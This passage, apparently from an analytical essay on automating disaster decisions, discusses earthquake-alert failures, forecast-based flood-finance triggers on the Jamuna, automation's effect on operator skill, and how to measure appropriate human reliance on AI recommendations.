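Earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela in June 2026 and killed more than 2,000 people. Simon reports that the system sent 11.4 million alerts, 1.4 million of them at the highest level, which is far better than in 2023. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes users' screenshots of an alert that gave a magnitude of 6.2, so the system may still have underestimated the magnitude at first. Nobody can calculate a hit rate from these figures without knowing how many people should have received the highest-level alert.

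On 4 December 2025, the US Geological Survey's automatic ShakeAlert system warned people about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. The system needs data from at least four sensors before it sends an alert, and it had data from five. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that three of the stations gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise. Requiring four sensors protects well against independent faults, but much less when one fault affects three stations. Staff watch the system around the clock, but according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, they checked the data only after the alert had gone out.

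These failures are reasons to improve the rule. They don't show that a person should approve each alert, because the alert would often be useless by the time anyone had approved it. But few other hazards leave so little time. Matias and Brandt put the warning time at up to 24 hours for flash floods in cities and up to 15 days for cyclones. Agencies that automate decisions about these hazards usually need a justification other than lack of time.

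### When the aim is to remove discretion

Officials may delay a decision because it is expensive or unpopular, and donors often wait for pictures of a disaster before paying for relief. Forecast-based finance, also called anticipatory action, is meant to prevent these delays. Donors and relief organisations agree in advance how much money to release, to whom and for what, and a trigger starts the work when a forecast crosses a threshold. *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (United Nations in Bangladesh, 2026) reports 24 such mechanisms, with more than $36 million arranged in advance.

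Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, examines the trigger that the United Nations and its partners used for the Jamuna river in a 2020 pilot. It had two stages, both based on forecasts for the gauging station at Bahadurabad:

- **Readiness:** a global model gives a chance of more than 50 percent, ten days ahead, that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days. In that model, this is a one-in-five-year flood.
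- **Activation:** the national forecasting centre's five-day forecast shows the river rising more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level and staying there for three days.

The river reached the readiness trigger on Saturday 4 July 2020, and the UN's emergency fund released the money within four hours. A committee might easily have waited, because the national forecast still showed the water falling over the next five days. The activation trigger followed on 11 July, and the river crossed the level on 14 July, a day earlier than forecast. By the time the water became life-threatening, more than 220,000 people had received help.

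The longer record is less impressive. Hassan compared the readiness trigger with what the river did in the years since 1987.

| | River exceeded the activation level | River stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness trigger reached | 2 years (1988, 2019) | 3 years (1995, 2003, 2004) |
| Readiness trigger not reached | 3 years (2013, 2016, 2017) | All other years |

A flood occurred in two of the five years when the readiness trigger would have started preparations, and the trigger missed three of the five floods. When it misses a flood, people can still get help because the activation trigger can release the money, but agencies then have at most five days to find the right households and pay them. These eight events are too few to estimate the error rates precisely.

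In 2024, two organisations got different results on the same river. A UN framework for the Jamuna activated on 4 July, four days before the flood, according to ReliefWeb. Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025) reports that it reached 478,140 people. The Bangladesh Red Crescent's own protocol relied on the same two forecasting centres, but IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2025) dates both its readiness trigger and the flood's impact to 9 July. Volunteers collected data on about 5,800 households in two days. On 14 July the forecast showed the river falling, and a committee decided against the second stage. The Red Crescent paid none of the 21,000 people to whom it had planned to give cash.

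The committee followed the rule, so the designers had made this decision in advance. In September, the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) appealed for money to help 400,000 people affected by that year's monsoon floods. It isn't clear how many of them lived along the Jamuna, so the appeal doesn't prove that the trigger missed a flood there.

People also kept some discretion while the rule was operating. In 2020, the national forecast covered only five days and could not show whether the water would stay high for three days after that. So the monitoring team consulted other models and made its own judgment.

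### What a threshold implies

The cost-loss rule turns the cost of acting and the loss it prevents into a threshold, and it also works backwards. Anyone who sets a threshold is implying how much worse it is to miss the event than to act:

Loss from a missed event / cost of acting = 1 / threshold

| Threshold for acting | Implied loss from a missed event |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times the cost of acting |
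| 20% | 5 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.25 times |

A threshold of 50 percent implies that a missed flood is only twice as bad as an unnecessary response, though it can look neutral because it means acting when the event is more likely than not. The river town's threshold of 10 percent implies that a missed flood is ten times as bad. An engineer who chooses either threshold implicitly puts a value on a life, even without having thought about it.

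The loss in this calculation is only the harm that action prevents. If early cash prevents half the harm of a flood, a 50 percent threshold implies that the total harm is four times the cost of the programme. Agencies may also set a high threshold because a fund that can pay only once a season would be unable to respond to a later flood, or because donors may abandon a scheme after several false activations. Designers should openly count both as costs of acting.

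The Red Crescent's 2024 accounts allow a rough check of the 50 percent threshold. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Operations Update #1* (2026) gives a budget of 259,432 Swiss francs, of which 248,188 remained unspent. Preparing for a payment that was never made therefore cost about 11,200 francs. If this is the full cost of a false readiness alarm, a 50 percent threshold implies that being unprepared for a real flood would cost only about 22,500 francs, or roughly 5 francs for each of the 4,200 households due to receive cash. That seems far too low. The accounts leave out the time of more than 300 volunteers and any loss of trust among people who gave their details but received no cash, but a cheap preparatory step should probably still have a threshold below 50 percent. The UN fund has more reason for caution, because it approves the money at the readiness stage.

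In Hassan's back-test over the 33 monsoon seasons from 1987 to 2019, following the trigger would have meant paying for five preparations and suffering three unprepared floods. Never preparing would have meant five unprepared floods. If preparation always costs the same and prevents all the harm that comes from being unprepared, the trigger is better than never preparing only if an unprepared flood costs more than 2.5 times as much as preparing. If it costs more than about nine times as much, agencies would do better to prepare every year, whatever the forecast.

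A trigger also has a severity threshold, which determines whose losses count. In 2015, researchers surveyed the height of houses in four unions (small local government areas) in Bogra district and asked residents when flooding became most severe. Residents said it was when water reached the floor of the house and forced them to leave, which happens at about one metre above the danger level. The designers subtracted 15 centimetres to allow for forecast error. But crops and grazing land flood at the danger level, and latrines and wells flood before the house. A farmer who loses the rice crop but whose house stays dry may therefore get nothing. Hassan recommends separate triggers for different sectors, including one for farming at a lower water level.

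The rule also requires the river to be above the activation level for three days, so the 39 hours it spent above that level in late June 2020 did not count.

Comes argues that automation shifts power towards the people who design the protocols and choose the data, algorithms and thresholds. For the Jamuna trigger, these were mostly specialists at the UN's humanitarian office, IFRC and the Bangladesh Red Crescent, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. Even their choice of model affected what counted as severe. In the global model, a flow of 100,000 cubic metres per second counts as a one-in-five-year flood, while Hassan's figures from the river gauge make it rarer than one in 50 years. By 2025, the readiness threshold was a one-in-ten-year flood in the version of the trigger described by Financial Protection Forum. A minister who doubled the required severity of a flood during a crisis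 would probably have to defend the decision in public, but few people notice such a change in a technical annex.

Moving the discretion is still an improvement in some ways. Designers usually set a threshold before they know which district will flood, so they have less opportunity to favour their own supporters. They also have time to consult residents, and critics can examine a written threshold. These advantages depend on publishing the threshold and the reasons for it.

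### Can a principle become an objective?

Relief organisations commit to principles that go beyond minimising expected loss. Humanity means relieving suffering wherever it occurs. Impartiality means helping people according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases. Solidarity, which European ethics advisers have proposed as a guide for crisis policy, means sharing burdens and standing by those worst affected. Comes points out that nobody has yet put such principles into a form a machine can use.

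Part of impartiality is easy to write into a program as a constraint. The program can ignore religion and ethnicity and give people with the same recorded need the same priority. But recorded need can be badly biased, as it was in the two districts whose residents reported through an app. A program that treats all reports equally will then neglect people who could not report.

The principles also leave open how to weigh one person's rescue against another's. Suppose the river town has 16 hours of boat time before dark. A boat can bring back ten people in an hour from a nearby street, where 100 are waiting on upper floors. It needs three hours to bring back ten from a remote hamlet, where 100 are waiting on roofs in greater danger.

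| Objective | Rescued from the street | Rescued from the hamlet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue as many people as possible | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Give both places equal numbers | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Start with those in the greatest danger | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Supporters of each plan could appeal to the principle of humanity. The first plan relieves the most people, and the third relieves the worst suffering. Impartiality seems to favour the third because it gives priority to urgent need, but the third plan rescues half as many people as the first.

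A preference model is a formula that represents how someone makes such trade-offs. The simplest one here gives each rescue from the street a value of 1 and each rescue from the hamlet a value of *w*. An hour of boat time rescues ten people from the street or, on average, 3.3 from the hamlet, so the model selects the first plan if *w* is below 3 and the third if it is above 3. It can select a plan that rescues equal numbers from both places only when *w* is exactly 3, and that plan then ties with several others. A designer who thinks equality is important has to add a separate term for it, such as a penalty proportional to the difference between the numbers rescued from the two places.

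Analysts can find *w* by asking people how many rescues from the street they would give up for one from the hamlet. Many will find the question offensive, especially if it weighs lives against money. Psychologists call it a taboo trade-off when people exchange something they hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. The boat plan weighs lives against other lives, so it is a tragic choice rather than a taboo one.

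A designer who refuses to put a value on life still has to weigh lives against the cost of evacuation. If a program gives a life infinite value, it has to evacuate the town however small the chance of a death, so the town would never be occupied. The designer could instead add a rule against leaving anyone at home when the chance of a flood is above 5 percent. But this rule accepts a 4 percent risk to save the cost of an evacuation, so the choice of threshold sets the trade-off.

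Research on taboo trade-offs can still show designers which trade-offs the public would reject. The software can then leave those to a person or exclude them no matter how much they would save. The principles of humanity and impartiality can therefore guide the objective and rule out some plans, but somebody has to choose the weights.

### When people's choices change under pressure

The weights may also depend on when analysts ask for them. Comes cites Persson and Tinghög (2023), who found that time pressure makes people favour equal solutions over efficient ones. In the boat example, a manager might choose to rescue 120 people when planning in spring, but choose to rescue equal numbers from each place, 80 in all, when the water is rising. A system that learned from the spring exercise would then recommend a plan the manager no longer wanted.

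The preference formed in calm conditions may well be the right one. People who plan in advance can work out that an even split would mean 40 fewer rescues, and residents of both places can join the discussion. Under pressure, a manager may favour an even split simply because it is easy to calculate and defend. If so, the manager has used a shortcut and would regret it later.

But people under pressure may also be responding to something they overlooked in the meeting. Accepting that only a fifth of the hamlet will get out is easier when nobody who lives there is on the telephone. The change in preferences doesn't show which set is better.

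Showing people what their choice would do is one way to distinguish a shortcut from a value. Managers who still want equal numbers after seeing on a screen that this means 40 fewer rescues probably care about equality, while those who change their minds were probably in a hurry. An exercise with a countdown could test this without a real flood by comparing the same managers' choices with and without the figures.

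Until there is evidence of this kind, a system should probably follow the preferences that people agreed on in advance. People can examine, debate and publish those preferences, which they cannot do with an impulse at two in the morning. This argument is weaker if the people affected by the plan had no part in the agreement. A manager may also have good reason to depart from the agreement after learning something new, for example that a boat can reach the hamlet in one hour instead of three.

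### The case for and against automatic rules

The strongest evidence in favour of automatic rules concerns speed. In Bangladesh in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 300 villages to three groups of 2,250 households each. Every household received a payment worth $43. The first group got it two days before the flood, the second about three weeks after the peak, and the third about eight weeks after. Financial Protection Forum reports that households paid before the flood had better food security and mental health and resorted less to harmful ways of coping. These advantages lasted between eight weeks and three months. The study compared payment dates, not ways of deciding, so it supports triggers only to the extent that they get money out sooner than a committee would.

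Automatic rules can also be more consistent than people. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) tested an autonomous agent on a series of decisions about disaster images and social media posts. It was 39 percent more accurate than human operators experienced in disasters. However, most of the decisions were about whether a post was informative or how badly a building was damaged, and the correct answers came from labels in existing datasets. An agent trained on those datasets has an advantage at matching their labels. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would choose between a street and a hamlet, where no label gives the correct answer.

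A rule agreed in advance can also reduce political delay. A river forecast from an international centre is harder to influence than the survey figures that officials and donors put pressure on in Yemen. But politicians can still refuse to fund the scheme, or set the threshold so high that the scheme hardly ever pays out.

The main weakness of automatic rules is that designers base them on past events. The activation level on the Jamuna was meant to mark roughly a one-in-ten-year flood, but the river exceeded it in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests that climate change or silt in the channel may be responsible. The Android system had a similar problem in 2023, when an earthquake was far larger than its algorithm could handle. Designers can revise a rule after such a failure, but too late for the event that revealed the problem. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework*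 (2025) describes a revised rule for Bangladesh.

How much a wrong activation matters depends on whether people can recover from it. If the flood never comes, a poor household still has its $43, so most of the money is not wasted. An unnecessary hospital evacuation can kill a patient. Even an alert to take cover has risks. At least 359 people were injured in Istanbul in April 2025, mostly because of panic, although Mousavi and colleagues could not tell whether the alerts had increased or reduced the injuries. A trigger for cash can therefore have a low threshold and run without approval, while one for moving patients needs either a much better forecast or a person who can look at the ward.

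Responsibility is also harder to assign when no one made the decision on the day. Dcruz and colleagues argue that it may be unreasonable to hold either operators or manufacturers fully accountable for errors they could not foresee or control. After the false alert in Nevada, California's governor pointed to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Department of the Interior called the cause purely technical. Members of Congress wrote to the Geological Survey to ask, among other things, what criteria determine whether an alert goes out (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). An agency can make such questions easier to answer if, before it uses a trigger, it names the person who approved the threshold and sets a date when someone must review it.

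## Better routine performance, worse recovery from failure

Agencies that automate a decision often keep a person in reserve to take over if the machine fails. In the river town, the software might handle every ordinary storm, and the manager would step in only when it breaks down or gives an absurd answer. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement makes people worse at taking over.

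### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about operators in industrial plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators usually have to check that the automatic system is working and take over if it isn't.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and swings above and below it. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner again, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

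Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

The person taking over also needs to know what is happening now. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for this. Similarly, a manager alerted by the software at midnight has to find out, as the water rises, what a manager who has followed the river all afternoon already knows, such as which stream rose first and which road is already wet.

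Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who worked on aircraft icing safety systems, note that autopilots have contributed to accidents by masking the effect of ice on the controls.

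These problems matter most when a person has to take over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the person needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Automation instead leaves them with less skill, and their own ineffective corrections add to their work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

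Each step of the argument is plausible, but Bainbridge did not measure how large the effects are. The argument also applies a little differently to emergencies, because no manager gets much practice with catastrophic floods, even without automation. Automation takes away the work of handling ordinary storms, which is the closest most managers get to such practice.

### What 18 experiments found

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

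| Measure | Experiments | Mean tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation works | 16 | .509 |
| Manual performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Suppose an experiment tests software at low, medium and high degrees of automation, which makes three pairs to compare. Tau is the share of pairs in which more automation went with better performance, minus the share in which it went with worse performance. It is 1 if performance improves in all three pairs, 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33, if it improves in two and worsens in one, and −1 if it worsens in all three. The researchers counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties, which requires a small adjustment to the formula.

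Tau therefore shows how consistent an effect is but not how large. A value of −.337 doesn't mean that recovery becomes a third worse, and an experiment with a small but significant loss can produce the same value as one with a very large loss.

The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Routine performance improved with automation in 12 of 16 experiments, while manual performance after a breakdown worsened in 5 of 9. The results for manual performance (p = .031) and situation awareness (p = .049) are significant only in one-sided tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, putting them above the usual cut-off of .05.

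The researchers also found that the harm appears mainly when designers go from automating analysis to automating the choice of action. Across six experiments that compared the two, the mean tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. This may be because people who choose the action themselves keep track of the situation and can carry on when the machine stops. A manager who reads an automated flood map still has to decide whether to evacuate in every storm, but one who approves automated recommendations may stop thinking the decision through.

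The −.90 figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The explanation may well be right, but it needs more evidence.

Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Such experiments can show that people lose track of what is happening during a session, but they cannot test whether skills fade over years, which is a large part of Bainbridge's argument.

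### Pilots who received wrong advice

A machine can also fail by giving a wrong answer, and then the person may not know they need to take over. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied this in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* by dividing 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, one had a status display that showed where ice had formed, and one had a command display that recommended what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. The displays were right 70 percent of the time.

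Bragg and colleagues, whose team included Sarter, report how often the pilots stalled, meaning that the aircraft lost lift:

| Information from the aid | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

They do not give separate rates for the two displays. Inaccurate information from either display left pilots worse off than with no aid, and the harm was greatest with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.

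If these rates apply to all the approaches, the pilots with an aid stalled on 39 percent of them (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89). They would have stalled less often without it, even though it was right 70 percent of the time.

Sarter's team still considered command displays useful when a pilot has to respond at once, as in a stall. They preferred status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. Decisions to evacuate usually fit the conditions for status displays, which is a reason to give the manager a good map before a recommendation.

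Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also compared support for analysis with support for choice, in a simulated command-and-control task. Their experiment has a tau of .837 for the main task while the automation worked and .707 for a simultaneous second task. It is one of the four with no figure for manual performance after a breakdown. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a separate experiment, in which reliable automation helped controllers detect conflicts between aircraft better and sooner. Their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect.

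### The dispute over expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment counted only towards routine performance, so the figures for failure leave out the stalls that followed wrong advice.

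Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the trade-off on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight licensed crews worked through operating procedures, once manually and three times with different degrees of automation. In each run, a relief valve that should have closed stayed open, and the software could not continue with the procedure. Later events opened the faulty valve again, and the crew had to close a second valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

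More automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on how well they dealt with the fault. Their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues said that this was not a proper test and raised five objections:

- The valve had failed, not the support system. Software that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
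- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators to rate the importance of different readings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real effect.
- The crews themselves reported more trouble staying involved when more of the procedure was automated.

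They regard the question as open for real workplaces.

The exchange resumed in 2024 with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, in which Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers often define failure too narrowly, and used three aviation incidents to show what such a definition leaves out. This bears on the first objection because an operator who loses the machine's help has to cope without it, whether the fault lies in the software or in a valve that the software depends on.

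The journal published 15 commentaries on the article. Endsley, who defined situation awareness, criticised the earlier nuclear study for its small sample, its measure of situation awareness and its lack of competing tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had dealt with several problems at once. They also cited a larger analysis, with two more scenarios, in which they again found no effect of automation on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). They defended their measure of situation awareness by arguing that no measure has been properly validated for this kind of work. They suggested that the crews' own doubts could reflect unfamiliarity with the software or a dislike of automation.

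The larger analysis weakens the objection about sample size, though it cannot rule out a small effect. The lack of a routine performance measure is still a problem, as is the doubt about what the importance ratings measured. The nuclear study is a good reason not to assume that more automation always makes experts worse at handling faults. It provides little evidence about what happens when the software itself gives a wrong answer, and the icing experiment shows that professionals can perform very badly in that situation.

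None of these studies tested emergency managers, who may be more vulnerable than the nuclear crews because few of them rehearse a specific failure with a full team in a realistic simulator. The failures in most experiments are also simpler than those a disaster might cause. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of 164 studies of automated driving, of which only two involved a failure that arose from how the parts of a system worked together. A flood could easily cause such a failure, for example if debris jams a gauge and the software takes its steady reading to mean that the water isn't rising.

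### The break-even failure rate

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that software gains the river town 2 units on each decision it handles properly, compared with a manager who is in practice, and loses 100 units each time it fails. If it fails in a share f of decisions, the average gain is

2 × (1 − f) − 100 × f

This is zero when f = 2/102, or just under 2 percent.

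| Failure rate | Gain over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,490 |
| 1% | 980 |
| 2% | −40 |
| 5% | −3,100 |

Here, software that is right 95 percent of the time still does considerable harm. The same reasoning applies to the icing aid, where accurate information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points and inaccurate information raised it by 59. The aid would reduce stalls overall only if it were wrong less than about 17 percent of the time.

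More automation may change both the gain and the loss. If it raises the gain to 3 units but the loss to 200, because the manager has less practice and a poorer grasp of the situation, the break-even rate falls to 1.5 percent. Training that halves the original loss to 50 raises the break-even rate to 3.8 percent. The town could therefore make the same software worthwhile by training its staff.

### Why the failure rate may be higher in a crisis

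An agency usually measures a system's reliability over all its past uses, most of which were routine. Suppose that 990 of the town's 1,000 decisions are routine and ten come in a crisis. The software fails in 0.5 percent of the routine decisions and 20 percent of the crisis ones, or about seven times in total. That overall failure rate of 0.7 percent is well below the break-even point.

On average, the software improves a routine decision by 1.5 units and worsens a crisis decision by 18.4. It is still worth having overall, but it does harm in the ten decisions where the town most needs help. Switching it off when a crisis begins would avoid this harm only if the manager could still do the work as well as someone who does it regularly, and Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that.

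Failures can cluster in a crisis for several reasons. Conditions may be unlike those in a model's training data, and equipment may have to work in conditions its designers never planned for. Skraaning and Jamieson cite an analysis of the Fukushima nuclear accidents that found the second problem. The analysis also found that interactions between automatic components led to different outcomes in similar plants hit by the same disaster. A disaster can also disrupt many sensors at once, as faulty communications did before the false alert in Nevada. The loss from each failure may also exceed 100 units, because the manager who has to notice and correct it is already overloaded.

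The agency can't easily learn from experience how often the software fails in a crisis. Even if the software worked through ten crises without failing, its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Staff could learn more by running the software on past disasters with some gauges disconnected, but they can only test the failures that somebody has thought of.

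## How to tell over-reliance from reasonable trust

Whether someone trusts a machine too much depends on how good the alternative is and on what the person could have known at the time, but the most common measure of over-reliance ignores both. For example, software that fails in 20 percent of crisis decisions may still be worth following if the manager would fail in 40 percent of them.

### The usual definition

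Researchers usually call it over-reliance when a person accepts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and under-reliance when they reject one that turns out to be right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines the terms this way. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of an AI model's wrong decisions that participants matched. Ten of the 22 experimental papers reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) took this approach.

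The usual definition works well when people can find the right answer themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, and anyone who accepted a wrong exit could have discovered the mistake by tracing the path. But people can't check in advance whether a flood will come. Suppose software recommends evacuating a district with a 30 percent chance of flooding, and the manager of the river town, who would not otherwise have evacuated it, accepts. This is the right decision because the risk is above the town's 10 percent threshold. Yet in seven out of ten such cases no flood comes, and the usual definition would count the manager's decision as over-reliance.

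*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) raises two objections to judging reliance by its outcome. Nobody can tell whether the reliance was appropriate until the outcome is known. Identical cases can also be judged differently. For example, two people with the same details might apply for a loan and get the same AI recommendation, but only one of them defaults. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is surely sensible, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

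One proposal is that a person relies on a machine appropriately if they accept its recommendation when it is expected to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. That expectation has to be based on what the person could know at the time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) sets the same condition for any definition of appropriate reliance.

### A definition that does not depend on luck

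Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into quantities that researchers can calculate. They treat the person's own judgement and the machine's recommendation as advice from two advisers, and work out how well someone could do by choosing between them. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the machine's answer when the two differ:

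γ = P(final decision = machine's answer | machine and person disagree)

Cases where they agree don't count, because nobody can tell whom the person followed.

The appropriate level of reliance on a machine is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both the person's and the machine's answers, knows how often each is right in similar cases, and picks the answer more likely to be right. A person over-relies on the machine if they follow it more often than this decision-maker would, and under-relies if they follow it less often.

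Someone can have the right reliance level and still follow the machine in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues also compare scores. In the table, S is the score for a decision, E is the average, and v is everything the decision-maker can see.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | R₀ = max(E[S(machine)], E[S(person)]) | The score from always following the better adviser |
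| Rational benchmark | R = E[max(E[S(machine) given v], E[S(person) given v])] | The score from choosing the better adviser case by case |
| Value of rational complementation | Δ = R − R₀ | The most that choosing case by case can add |
| Actual performance | B = E[S(actual decision)] | The score the person achieves |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Rᵐ = highest possible score at the person's reliance level | The score from following the machine equally often, but in the best cases |
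| Reliance loss | (R − Rᵐ) / Δ | The loss from following the machine too often or too rarely |
| Discrimination loss | (Rᵐ − B) / Δ | The loss from following it in the wrong cases |

Both losses are fractions of the gain available from choosing case by case whether to rely on the software. Measuring them in lost score keeps harmless errors from looking serious. For example, if the manager and the software were both guessing, the score would not depend on how often the manager relied on the software.

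### One hundred disagreements

Suppose the manager and the software disagree 100 times about whether a street will flood, so one of them is right each time. In 60 cases, the street is along the river, where the software has plenty of gauges and is right 90 percent of the time. In the other 40, any flooding would come up through the drains, and the software is right only 25 percent of the time. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

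| Way of deciding | Right on river streets (60) | Right on drain streets (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the software | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| Never follow it | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Follow it on river streets only | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Follow it 80% of the time on both | 44.4 | 14 | 58.4 |
| Follow it 80% of the time, in the best cases | 54 | 20 | 74 |

The rational baseline is 64 correct decisions and the rational benchmark is 84, so choosing case by case can add 20. The appropriate reliance level is 60 percent. A manager who follows the software 80 percent of the time, regardless of the street, over-relies on it and gets 58.4 decisions right. At 80 percent reliance, the manager could get at most 74 right, by following the software on every river street and half of the drain streets.

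- Reliance loss: (84 − 74) / 20 = 0.5
- Discrimination loss: (74 − 58.4) / 20 = 0.78

The losses add up to more than 1 because the manager does worse than someone who always follows the software.

An agency that saw this manager over-relying might tell them to trust the software less. Suppose the manager then follows it 60 percent of the time on both kinds of street. The reliance level is now exactly right, so the reliance loss is zero, but the discrimination loss doubles to 1.56 and the number of correct decisions falls to 52.8. The software is right in 64 of the 100 disagreements, so a manager who rejects more of its recommendations without distinguishing between the two kinds of street mostly rejects correct ones.

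Telling the manager that the software is poor at predicting floods from drains would help much more. A manager who used this knowledge but still followed the software 80 percent of the time would get 74 right. Following it less often would be an improvement only once the manager had this knowledge. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, reducing one loss will probably affect the other.

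At a reliance level of 80 percent, the usual measure makes the same manager clearly appear to trust the software too much, even though the manager would do better by trusting it every time. The manager accepts about 29 of the software's 36 wrong answers and rejects about 13 of its 64 right ones. Even the rational decision-maker accepts six wrong answers and rejects ten right ones, and so would appear to both over-rely and under-rely.

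Another ten of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two newer measures, which cover only cases where the person and the machine disagree at first. One is how often a person who was wrong switches to the machine's right answer, and the other is how often a person who was right resists the machine's wrong answer. These measures are closer to what matters, but the scores still depend on the outcome. The rational decision-maker in the flood example would score 84 percent on one and 83 percent on the other, even though nobody with the same information could do better overall.

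### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three published experiments, none of which involved an emergency.

In a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The original analysis ranked ways of presenting the AI's advice by how well participants did and how often they accepted it. A reanalysis shows that always following the AI would have beaten the participants in every condition. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little from adding human judgement, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

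Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. On questions from a law school admission test, people with the AI did better than the people or the AI alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no clear further improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues analysed the study and found that participants did follow the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Participants achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, and nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

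In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, participants who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped people follow the AI about as often as they should, without helping them tell when it was right.

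The size of the discrimination losses is less certain than their importance. Each review or test question is nearly unique, so the data can't show how often each adviser is right on cases just like it. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed the rational decision-maker knew how each case turned out, which gives an upper limit on the benchmark. In the flood example, this would raise the benchmark from 84 to 100 and count bad luck as poor discrimination, much as the usual definition does. They then repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower limit, and reached the same conclusions.

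### When checking takes time

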